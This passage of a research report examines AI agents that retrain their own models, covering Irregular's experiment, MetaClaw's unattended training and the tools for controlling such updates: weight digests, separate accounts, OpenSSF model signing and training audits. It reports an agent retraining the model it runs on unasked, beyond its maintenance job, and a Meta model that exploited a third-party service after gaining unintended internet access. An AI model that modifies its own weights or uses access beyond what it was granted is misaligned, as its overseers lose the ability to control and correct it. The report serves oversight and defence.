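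This is early evidence. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The group tested one family of models on mathematics, and the three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues also gave the model its weights to edit, whereas Irregular's agent had an ordinary maintenance job. They still want a person to approve every model made by a model.

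These results mean that an operator has to protect the weights file itself. An agent can run on the model without permission to change that file, since the server only has to read it. The operator can also compute the file's digest every hour and compare it with the digest of the approved version, which would reveal even a 0.016% edit. The comparison should run on a machine that the agent can't reach, because an agent with full control of the server could change the comparison program as well as the weights.

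### How far the result carries

Irregular made self-modification possible by giving the agent an unknown language to handle, a shared model, training tools, a way to deploy and an open-ended instruction. Many operators' agents would lack at least one of these. A company that uses a model on a vendor's servers has no weights for an agent to change, and one that hosts its own model may have no training software on the same machines. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can retrain the model it runs on without being asked, but not how often agents in ordinary use will.

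Irregular's setting is less artificial for operators whose agents keep learning. The furniture shop already has the weights, the training code, nightly data and a script that deploys new adapters. If its coding agent works on the same servers under an account with wide permissions, the shop has unintentionally created most of Irregular's conditions. The shop would also find it harder to notice an unauthorised update, because it routinely deploys new adapters.

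Another reason for caution is that Irregular sells testing, and operators who worry about their agents are more likely to buy it. Outside researchers could check the kelp experiment fairly easily, since it needs only an open-weight model, an invented language and ordinary training software. The main finding is also plausible without much trust in the company, because the agent used a standard method to solve its problem.

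In August 2026, Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured one of its cybersecurity tests and accidentally given a Meta model internet access, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. The incident has no direct bearing on the kelp result, but it shows that even a specialist can give an agent more access than intended, so an operator should test the limits on an agent's account by trying to get past them.

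### Irregular's controls at the furniture shop

Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model at all and how someone evaluates and approves the resulting model. The first control matters because it is hard to determine all the effects of training, so an operator that relies on testing alone will sometimes approve a change it would not have wanted.

Suppose the shop asks its coding agent to fix a tool that turns staff questions into stock queries, and this tool runs on the same model as the customer-service agent. The request should say whether the agent may change only the tool's code and instructions or may also propose new weights. The shop can enforce this limit through the permissions on the agent's account. If training is allowed, the account can read the weights and write to a holding folder, but it can't change the folder the server loads from, the server's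 settings or the approved checkpoints.

If the agent decides that training is the best fix, it trains an adapter and leaves it in the holding folder with a list of the data it used. Loading the adapter only for the stock tool would leave the customer-service and coding agents on their existing weights. Fewer things could then go wrong, though the stock tool could still reveal a customer's address.

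A program under a different account tests the adapter, which needs more than better stock queries to pass. If the adapter will change the shared model, the program must also test customer service, the coding agent's ordinary work, the refusals on the shop's list and any planted private values. The agent must not be able to edit these tests or the results. It also shouldn't review the update after the switch, because it would then be running on the weights under review.

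The person who approves the update should be responsible for everything that uses the changed weights. The manager who asked for better stock queries can judge whether the tool has improved, but has no particular reason to think about refunds. If only the stock tool uses the adapter, that manager may be the right approver, after someone has checked the training data. If the update changes the shared model, the head of support should have a say.

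The shop's deployment account then puts the adapter into service and logs the change where the agent can't write. The shop also keeps the previous version where the agent can't reach it. If the update goes wrong, the shop needs that version to serve customers, and it may also need it for the coding agent, so that the agent helping to investigate the fault isn't running on the faulty model.

These controls take time, and a small business may not have a separate analyst, engineer and approver. One person can keep the permissions apart by giving the agent an account that can't deploy and using another account to release the models that pass. This is less independent than a second person's review, but it prevents the agent from replacing the model while its owner is asleep. An owner who wants training to run without a decision each time, as MetaClaw's owners do, can authorise it in advance, but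 should specify which weights the agent may change and which programs may load them.

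## MetaClaw: a personal agent that trains while its owner is away

MetaClaw is open-source software that retrains a personal agent on its owner's conversations. Researchers at four American universities released it in March 2026, and *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers built it for OpenClaw, an agent that a person runs for their own use and can connect to more than 20 messaging channels. The owner operates the agent and is usually its only user, so nobody else is there to question an update. The owner turns training on once, and MetaClaw then changes the weights whenever the owner seems to be away.

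### Written rules first, training later

MetaClaw runs as a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to a language model and returns the answers. This lets it add text to each request and learn from what happens next.

When the agent fails at a task, a second language model reads part of the conversation and writes a short rule that would have prevented the failure. In one test, the agent had to update a project file. GPT-5.2 on its own scored zero because it overwrote the file without first making the backup that the task's checker required. With MetaClaw, GPT-5.2 had a rule about backups, written after a failure on the second simulated day. On the nineteenth day it made the backup and passed.

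The rule-writing model receives at most six failures at a time, with only the last 600 characters of the conversation and the first 500 of the agent's answer. It can therefore misjudge a mistake that began earlier in the conversation. But a bad rule is a few lines of text, so the owner can read and delete it.

Training takes longer. Another model, the judge, scores the agent's answers, and MetaClaw saves the scored conversations that did not end in failure. When it has enough of them, it waits for one of three signs that the owner is busy or asleep:

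- the time falls within sleeping hours that the owner has set, such as 23:00 to 07:00;
- nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for 30 minutes;
- the owner's Google Calendar shows a meeting.

A cloud service then trains a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, and MetaClaw swaps in the new weights. The swap pauses the agent for several minutes, so MetaClaw avoids working hours. If the owner comes back early, training stops and resumes at the next opportunity.

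MetaClaw does not train on the failures that led to a rule, because that would penalise the model for mistakes the rule already prevents. It also discards the saved conversations each time the rules change. This keeps the training data consistent, but an owner would need a separate log to find out later what an adapter learned from.

Xia and colleagues warn that training on too few conversations makes updates unstable. Yet the default batch in the project's documentation (aiming-lab, *MetaClaw*, 2026) is four samples, and each turn of a conversation counts as one, so a short exchange before bedtime could supply enough data for an update.

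### The 44 simulated workdays

Xia and colleagues wrote their own test of 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. The 30-day part has 346 questions about work on files and settings, which get harder every day. The 14-day part has 588 questions and tests whether the agent can learn unstated preferences, such as a date format, from feedback. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others require a file that must pass every automatic check.

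| Model and method | Accuracy, 30 days | Files completed, 30 days | Accuracy, 14 days | Files completed, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 with rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 with rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

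Rules alone improved both models' accuracy. The paper's headline 32% gain for Kimi K2.5 is relative and equals 6.9 percentage points. In the 30-day part, rules alone did not help Kimi K2.5 complete more files, but rules and training together did. For example, in a task that asked for a log entry with four fields, a rule specified the date format, but the model kept leaving out another field until training corrected this.

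The test didn't include training without rules, so it can't show how much training would achieve by itself. Xia and colleagues also give no margins of error. In the 14-day part, the trained model's daily file completion rate was about 9% at first and 100% on days 12 and 14, but there were 154 file tasks in total, so each day's figure is based on about eleven.

Training made Kimi K2.5 better at producing files but slightly less accurate on multiple-choice questions. The group did not measure whether the model still refused harmful requests, although self-training on harmless tasks weakened such refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

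Accuracy fell for every model and method in the last week of the 30-day part. It had often been above 50% in the first ten days, and Kimi K2.5 with rules and training had peaked at nearly 80% around day 19. By days 25 to 30, most models and methods scored below 30%. The questions had become harder and the untrained models fell too, so the drop is no sign that training had damaged Kimi K2.5. Xia and colleagues explain that rules are not enough for such tasks without stronger weights, but the model with trained weights scored about as low as the others by the end. MetaClaw's training therefore helped with tasks of moderate difficulty but helped little or not at all with the hardest.

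The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* notes that these figures do not translate directly to real use, and Xia and colleagues say the same about their simulation. They also tried the rules, without training, in a program that carries out research projects in 23 stages. The share of stages it had to retry fell from 10.5% to 7.9%, which is some evidence that rules help outside their own test.

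### One agreement for every later update

During setup, the owner chooses a model provider, enters a key for it and decides whether to enable training, which is off by default. Once the owner has enabled it, the ordinary start command runs both rule-writing and scheduled training. aiming-lab first called the command's default mode "madmax". The name had changed to "auto" by version 0.4.0, according to the copy of the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *aiming-lab/MetaClaw* (2026).

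The owner has given standing consent, which covers every later update. People do the same when they let a phone install its own updates, but a company has tested and signed each of those. MetaClaw's published algorithm swaps in the new weights after the training step without testing them. The furniture shop's head of support also approved updates in advance, but she set a standard that each adapter had to meet, while MetaClaw's owner sets only the hours in which an update may happen.

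An owner who enabled training on 1 March and got one update a week would have agreed to more than 40 successive versions by the end of the year. That consent may have been well informed at first, because the owner knew which model the agent used and how it behaved. By December it covers a model whose behaviour the owner could not have predicted, and the software does not prompt the owner to renew it.

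The owner doesn't decide what counts as an improvement either. By default the judge is GPT-5.2, which MetaClaw reaches through OpenAI's service. If the judge scored answers highly, training would make them more common even if the owner disliked them. The owner can choose another judge, but would first have to notice the problem. The Decoder describes a related system from Princeton, OpenClaw-RL, that learns from signals such as the user's replies and test results.

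The same software would work with narrower consent. During setup, the owner could agree to ten updates, or to a month of them, and list some tasks the agent must still do well and some requests it must still refuse. MetaClaw would test the new adapter on that list after each training session and swap it in only if it passed. It would then leave a message describing what it had done and keep the previous adapter. All this could happen at night, so the test would not take up the owner's working time.

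### What the owner can see and undo

The documentation describes a status command that shows whether the proxy is running, which mode it is in and what the scheduler is doing. It lists no command that shows past updates, compares two versions or restores an earlier adapter, and it doesn't mention signing updates. A configuration setting names a checkpoint from which to resume training. A skilled owner might use it to return to an earlier adapter, but the documentation doesn't present it as a rollback.

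Turning training off is simpler. If the owner restarts MetaClaw in its rules-only mode, the agent goes back to the provider's ordinary model and loses everything it learned through training. It keeps its rules, including those written while a faulty adapter was in use, and any memories, which MetaClaw has been able to store on the owner's computer since version 0.4.0. An owner cleaning up after a bad update would have to read through both.

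The adapter itself is stored by default as checkpoints on the servers of Tinker, a training service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. According to the company's *Manage Checkpoints*, a checkpoint stays there until the customer deletes it, unless it has an expiry date. Customers can list and download their checkpoints. Some contain only the weights, which is enough to put an old version back into service. Others also hold the state of the training process, which the owner needs to resume training exactly where it stopped.

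So the parts of a rollback exist, but the owner has to put them together. MetaClaw's documentation doesn't say whether the software saves a checkpoint before every swap. It says the uninstall command removes MetaClaw's data, extension and program files, but doesn't mention the checkpoints at the training service. Private text can survive in the weights, as Irregular's planted addresses did, so an owner who stops using MetaClaw should also check the training service for old adapters and delete them.

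The owner's legal position is fairly good. Under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train its own models on customers' data and lets customers keep and download modified versions of certain open models. But it can also suspend an account immediately, for example over a security risk. When an agreement ends, customers normally have 30 days to export their files, but the company makes no such promise to those who broke the terms. An owner who wants to keep the agent should therefore download the adapter before any dispute. Even then, the adapter is useless without Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights and won't fit on a home computer, so the owner would have to find another company to run the model.

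### Why GPT-5.2 could have rules only

Xia and colleagues trained only Kimi K2.5 because training requires a cloud service set up for that model. Moonshot AI has published Kimi K2.5's weights, so a service such as Tinker can offer training for it. Only OpenAI holds the weights of GPT-5.2, so outsiders could add rules to its instructions but could not train it on a service of their choosing.

In the 30-day part, changing both the weights and the rules brought Kimi K2.5 from 20 points behind the unaided GPT-5.2 to within half a point of it. That is a large benefit for an owner who wants a cheaper model or one that no vendor can withdraw. But GPT-5.2 with rules was still 3.4 points ahead, and in the 14-day part even the unaided GPT-5.2 was 5.3 points ahead.

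The two models also differ in who can object to a change. A rule that an owner gives GPT-5.2 works only within the limits OpenAI has trained into the model, and OpenAI can still refuse requests or close the account. When an owner trains Kimi K2.5, the new adapter can change the limits trained into that model, and Moonshot does not take part. Under Tinker's terms, Thinking Machines Lab may monitor customers' use but does not have to, whereas OpenAI says it tests every model that customers fine-tune on its service.

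### What Moonshot can still do

Moonshot can set conditions in its licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists the model under a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use and change software almost freely. The only condition Moonshot added to the licence of a closely related model is that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". That condition has nothing to do with safety and would never apply to a personal agent.

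Other developers ask for more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's published models and modified versions of them, forbids removing safeguards in order to do things the policy prohibits, such as making malicious code. The rule is aimed at people who mean to misuse the model. An owner whose agent's refusals weaken by accident over months of training has probably not broken it, and the company would be unlikely to learn of the change.

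Moonshot may have more influence over the companies that run its models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence of a later, larger model released in July. Businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. The blog Interconnected says almost all such platforms already exceed that threshold. Moonshot could use these agreements to require safety tests of customers' adapters, but the clause Willison quotes does not require them, and the licence does not apply to copies of Kimi K2.5 that people already have.

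A developer can also publish a reference digest for each file it releases, so that owners can check their downloads. With MetaClaw, the base model would still match its digest after a year of updates because the adapter is a separate file. Moonshot has never seen the adapter, so it can't publish a digest for it. If someone merged the adapter into the base weights, the result would not match any digest Moonshot had published.

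Customers of a hosting company have no files to check, but they can partially check a hosted copy of Moonshot AI's models with tests that compare it with official results. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company wrote the tests after finding widespread differences between its own service and other companies' copies. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. The tests cover mathematics, images, coding and the use of tools, so they could reveal that an adapter had made the model less capable, but they do not measure refusals.

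Moonshot cannot refuse, inspect or recall an update. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, without users having to do anything. If Moonshot found a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, it could publish a warning and a better model, but each owner would have to decide whether to switch. Owners who switched would lose their training, because an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on.

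### Training that resists later tampering

A developer that can't control later updates might try to make some of them fail, which is the idea behind tamper-resistant training. In one form, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to train a safeguard away and adjusts the weights so that these attempts make less progress.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their safeguards survived hundreds of further training steps but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined such claims and found that modest changes to the evaluation could make a safeguard look much weaker than its developers had reported. A good result in one set of tests therefore does not guarantee durability.

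In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about biological threats from the data before training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times better than earlier methods, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method can't help a model that is already public.

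By 2026, developers could make one narrow kind of dangerous knowledge considerably harder to restore, at least in small models. But the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models after release.

None of this provides a check on MetaClaw's updates. The studies cover people who deliberately remove safeguards, mostly those concerning weapons and similar dangers. They don't show whether the agent would still decline to forward a private message after months of training. Developers also can't make the weights resist every change, because a large part of the reason to publish a model is to let owners adapt it.

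### How free should an owner be to modify the agent?

A developer who had used MetaClaw for a few weeks explained on DEV Community why they built their own version. The original could train only through cloud services, and they wanted to use their own graphics processors for privacy, cost and flexibility. The privacy argument is strong because MetaClaw's standard set-up can send an owner's conversations, which may cover work, family or health, to a model provider, an OpenAI judge model and a training service. Training on one's own machines removes at least the training service from that list.

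Owners also have reason to avoid depending on vendors. Companies that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano lost their models when OpenAI shut the base model down. Someone with a copy of Kimi K2.5 and an adapter can keep using both as long as they have access to a machine that can run them.

Researchers need this freedom too. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reports that Thinking Machines Lab aims to enable more people to study advanced models and "customize them to their needs". The company has an interest in saying so because it sells the customising service, but Shao and colleagues' experiments, for example, did depend on models that outsiders could train.

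The same company's policy for its own published models forbids many uses and makes people who offer a modified model to others responsible for what those others do with it. It also requires them to tell users about any known material limitations. An owner who never tests an agent after training has little to disclose, so this rule works only if someone tests the agent. The International AI Safety Report accepts that open-weight models bring benefits, especially to people with fewer resources, but warns that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model runs where nobody monitors it.

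An OpenClaw agent can also write to the owner's colleagues, friends and customers, who never agreed to its training and can't tell when its weights have changed. The owner can't consent for them. The legal duties of someone who modifies a model are a matter for the EU AI Act.

Most owners can control the training themselves, for privacy and independence, and still test the model afterwards, because the test can run on their own computer without anyone else seeing the results. That test wouldn't stop an owner who wants to remove a safeguard against weapons advice, since it would only confirm that the removal had worked. Someone else would have to refuse, and with open weights only the companies that train or host the model are in a position to do so. An owner with enough hardware can train and run the model without those companies.

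## OpenSSF Model Signing: what a signature on weights proves

Operators who keep training adapters, like the furniture shop and MetaClaw's owners, accumulate files that look alike. A file's name doesn't show whether it is the one that passed last night's tests, so the operator needs a signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of shared software, has a standard way to sign models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of the signing program in April 2025 and made the signature format a standard in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) explains the format.

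### Signing a two-file adapter

The shop's adapter 42 consists of a weights file and a small settings file that gives, among other things, the size of the matrices and the name of the base model. The signing program computes a digest of each file with SHA-256, a standard method that produces 64 characters however large the file is. It then lists the file names with their digests in a manifest.

One signature covers the whole manifest, which prevents someone from combining the weights from adapter 42 with the settings from adapter 41. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but both files in that mismatched pair would have valid signatures, and they might not work properly together. For very large models, the program can split a file into parts and compute the digests in parallel.

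Next, the program wraps the manifest in a statement in the in-toto format, which software developers already use for signed claims. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement contains the files it applies to (the subject) and what the signer claims about them (the predicate). In a plain model signature, the signer claims nothing about how the model was trained or tested.

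The program signs the statement and stores it in a separate file with the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check it. The adapter's own files don't change, so a server that doesn't support signatures can still load them.

The shop can sign with a private key, which it has to keep secret for as long as anyone relies on it, or with a login. The login method uses Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that offers free signing tools and a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the login method. A person or an automated job proves its identity through an account provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate tied to that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in a public log that can be added to but not changed. The log entry lets a verifier check the signature long after the certificate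 has expired.

The log also helps the shop notice unexpected signatures. If its release account signs one adapter a night, the log should show 365 entries a year under that identity. An entry from a Saturday afternoon would suggest that an insider or a thief had used the account, but the shop will notice it only if somebody checks the log. The log is public, so outsiders could also see how often the shop updates its agent. A shop that minds this can sign with an ordinary key or run a private copy of Sigstore.

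The server's start-up script has to verify adapter 42 before loading it. The verification program checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

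### One changed byte, or the wrong signer

Suppose a failing disk, or someone with access to the folder, changes one byte of the weights file. The table shows what the verifier would find. The digests are invented and shortened to their first and last four characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7d1e…c204 | 03fa…91be |
| Settings | b85a…6f37 | b85a…6f37 |

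The first row doesn't match, so verification fails and the script should not load the adapter. The digests don't show how much changed or whether the change matters, because changing one byte produces a completely different digest.

In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the software company Red Hat signed and verified Granite 3.2 2B, an open-weight model from IBM, then deleted the settings file and verified the model again. The second check reported a signature mismatch. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient if the folder also holds notes or logs, but risky if the server loads every file in it.

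Suppose an analyst trains her own version of adapter 42, signs it with her own login, and puts the adapter and signature in the shop's folder. Every digest matches and the signature is genuine. Verification fails only because the shop has set the program to accept just its release account's signatures. To check a Sigstore signature, the verifier has to supply both the expected identity and the account provider, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Anyone who can replace an adapter can probably replace the signature next to it, so a script that accepts any valid signature would detect accidental changes but not deliberate replacement.

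A signature stays valid after the shop withdraws its approval. If the head of support withdraws adapter 42 on Thursday, the adapter will still pass verification on Friday, and a script that reloads it by mistake will raise no error. The server therefore also needs a list of the digests the shop currently approves, and a rollback has to update that list. Signatures also help with the rollback, because the shop can use them to check that its stored copy of adapter 41 is the one it approved.

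Adapter 42's signature covers only the adapter's two files, but the agent also runs on the base model. The settings file identifies the base model by name, and different weights could have the same name. The shop has to verify the base model separately, using its developer's signature or a digest the shop recorded when it first tested the model.

### What the signature supports

CoSAI sorts signed claims into three kinds: integrity (the files have this digest), provenance (they came from this process and these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. Each claim also includes the identity of whoever makes it. For adapter 42, this gives four claims that are easy to confuse.

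| Claim | What would support it | Is a plain signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are unchanged | Matching digests | Yes, from the moment of signing |
| This party vouched for them | A valid signature from the expected identity | Yes, if nobody else can use that key or login |
| They came from this parent and this data | A provenance record and a reason to believe it | No |
| They behave safely | Tests that cover the likely harms | No |

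The first claim depends on when the signer signed. NVIDIA says in a blog post that it signs its models just before publishing them in NGC, its online catalogue. Customers can therefore tell whether a model changed after that, but not whether someone altered it between training and signing. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could tamper with the weights during this gap, and recommends signing as early as possible. The shop's training job should sign each adapter as soon as training finishes, and the release account should then sign it again.

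The second claim can mean less than it seems to, because a company can have a program sign every file it produces. The release account's signature on adapter 42 doesn't show that the head of support read the test results, or even that any existed.

A signature is no evidence for the third claim, because the signer can sign weights from any source. If Cursor had signed Composer 2, the signature would have been just as valid without any mention of Kimi K2.5. On the fourth claim, CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. OpenAI could have signed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the signature would have passed every check, because OpenAI did intend to release those weights.

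A producer can also sign statements about the third and fourth claims. CoSAI calls this the claimant model. The user decides whose claims to believe, and trusts a producer less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This gives producers a reason to be honest about things that users will eventually discover. It works less well when a model gradually refuses less, which users may never notice.

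CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers immune to negligence claims if a model fails. A signature could protect a company from blame for a tampered copy. But if the signed model itself caused the harm, the signature would be good evidence that the company had released it.

### Recording a chain of updates

An operator can support the third claim by adding signed records, called attestations, that describe each update. They all use the in-toto format and have the adapter's digest as their subject, but each has a different type of predicate. CoSAI suggests computing a single digest from the manifest, which the shop could use to refer to both of adapter 42's files. The table shows what the shop might record.

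| Record | Contents | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Digests of adapter 41, the base model and the conversation file; version of the training code; identifier and time of the run | Training system |
| Tests | Version of the test set, the scores and the pass marks | Testing account |
| Approval | The person or rule that accepted the update, and any limits on its use | Head of support, or the admission gate she set up |
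| Service | When adapter 42 went into use and when it was withdrawn | Deployment account |

Separate accounts sign the test results and approvals, so an agent that could train and deploy a model by itself, like Irregular's, still couldn't produce a passing result or an approval without those accounts' keys.

Each provenance record contains the parent's digest, so the shop can trace any adapter back to the base model. When the head of support finds the fault in adapter 42 on Thursday, she can also search for all of that adapter's descendants. The search returns 43 and 44, along with any experimental adapter that an analyst trained from them and forgot to report.

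Customers may later ask the shop to delete their conversations, and after one deletion the conversation file no longer matches its digest. The shop can avoid this by building a Merkle tree, which means computing a digest of each conversation and combining the digests in pairs until only one remains. The shop can then delete a conversation, keep its digest, and still show that the others were in the training data.

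Existing work covers parts of this record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an established framework for software, and its provenance records describe how a program was built and from what. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page, the contributor ralphbean describes how such a record could accompany a model signature. A separate project produces SLSA provenance for models trained through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, two services that run automated jobs.

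CoSAI's paper adds advice on what to sign and when to verify it, and defines three levels of maturity: signing single models, linking the signatures of related models, and attaching detailed records that a program can check against a policy. CoSAI's governing board approved the paper in September 2025, but it is not a formal standard.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for labels that show where an image or video came from, extends the same method to models in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The record for a fine-tuned model or LoRA adapter lists its base model and training data as ingredients, and a checkpoint's record lists the previous checkpoint and the data. This comes closest to what a learning agent needs. The record for adapter 42 would list the base model, adapter 41 and Monday's conversations. The document is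 guidance on using C2PA's specification, and it does not yet cover how to describe several models working together.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is the most ambitious proposal but has the weakest standing. It describes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. Each record contains the digests of the weights and of the previous record. If someone at the shop later rewrote the provenance of adapter 42 to hide a data source, the next record would no longer match.

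Sharif also wants the server to sign every answer, along with the digest of the weights that produced it. A customer who complained about an answer could then show which version had written it. The server could still sign a false digest, so the draft calls for evidence from the hardware that the stated weights were loaded. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body that accepts drafts from anyone. This version expired on 2 October 2026.

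If the original signature covers every file in the folder, adding a record such as a test result breaks it. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean proposes a single file to which producers, security teams and testers add signed records as a model passes between them. The server would check this file for the required approvals before running the model. This is also a proposal, not a standard.

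### Checking that the training happened as recorded

The shop's provenance record is only as reliable as the system that signed it. If the shop paid another company to train adapter 42, that company could skip half the training steps to save money, add its own data, and sign a record showing that it had done the training as agreed. A customer who doubts the record needs some way to check the training itself.

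Repeating the training and comparing the weights usually fails as a check, even when everyone is honest, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different models of processor combine the parts in different orders. Over many training steps, these rounding differences produce different weights and therefore a different digest.

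*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, 2026) describes a model of 1.61 billion weights, trained so that others could repeat the training exactly. The software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of machine, calculates each random number from its position in the sequence, and feeds in the training text in an order that doesn't depend on how many processors are running. Anyone can replay a step on a single graphics processor or an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published run. The fixed order of addition makes training slower.

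One machine can't feasibly replay the whole training run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps. Someone would have to assign the steps, because volunteers choosing at random would need about 7,500 checks on average to cover a 1,000-step run. The project also needs the data, the code and regular checkpoints to be published, which a company whose data includes private conversations can't do.

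A client who can see the data and the checkpoints can check a sample of steps instead. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for LoRA training. The training company records every step, saves regular checkpoints, and commits to all of them by handing over digests. The auditor chooses steps at random only after receiving the digests, so the company can't know in advance which ones to do properly. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that point and compares the results. The checkpoint has to include the state of the training process as well as the weights.

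Sampling works well against a company that cheats often but poorly against one that cheats only once. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of selecting a false one is 5% when there is one false step, 23% when there are five and 41% when there are ten. To have a 90% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180. Donaghy and colleagues make the same objection to sampling, since a few training examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

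ReplayAudit improves the odds of catching a false step by checking more of the steps that look unusual in the company's own records, such as those where the weights moved much further than normal. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When skipped updates fell outside the unusual group, the audit took 38% longer than plain random sampling. Xia, Xu and Wang set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have, so a real audit would probably save less time.

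A third approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to adapter training. The proof fails if the trainer used data outside the agreed set, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the settings. The checker sees a few digests and whether the training followed the agreed policy, but not the examples. This would suit the shop's private conversations, but the proofs take a great deal of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a full training run takes a prohibitive amount of computation for language models of the usual design.

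Liang and colleagues therefore have the trainer commit to the final weights and prove instead how well they score on text chosen by the auditor. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took. In benchmarks of particular operations, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. A complete proof could take longer. The proof also doesn't show where the weights came from, so a company could pass with a model it had copied.

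| Approach | What a successful check shows | What the checker has to see | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of every step (Donaghy and colleagues) | The training followed the published data and code | Data, code and checkpoints | 1.61 billion weights |
| Replay of sampled steps (Xia, Xu and Wang) | The sampled steps match the records | Data, checkpoints and records | 7 billion for a prototype audit; 14 billion for exact replay alone |
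| Proof about the final model (Liang and colleagues) | The weights reach a stated score | The proof and the auditor's own text | 13 billion, for part of the computation |

Kimi K2.5 is roughly 70 times larger than the largest of these. The gap matters less for the shop, because it trains only a small adapter. Replaying the entire nightly job on a second machine would roughly double the cost of training. If the two machines produced identical digests, the shop would know that the first had followed its recorded steps. Cursor's live training would be much harder to check from outside, even if the model were smaller, because an auditor would need the users' coding sessions.

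None of these checks would have caught the refund problem, because an honest replay would produce the same adapter. Xia, Xu and Wang likewise say their audit cannot detect harmful data that the client has agreed to. Proofs of training are useful against dishonest trainers, so an honest trainer who uses a bad reward still needs behavioural tests.

### Who signs, and whether servers refuse unsigned weights

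NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do so. IBM also signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. IBM signs under a shared identity named after the Granite preview, so the signature shows that IBM vouched for a model but not which person approved it.

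Google tried a different approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), the prototype signed each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's account. This takes no extra work from the uploader, which probably matters for adoption, but the signature shows only who uploaded the files. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) complained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, which introduced the signing program, that nothing on the model hubs shows whether an upload matches what its trainer intended. A signature made at upload doesn't show that either. Hugging Face, a major site for open-weight models, did not sign uploads when ralphbean wrote the proposal, though the signing project hoped to persuade it to.

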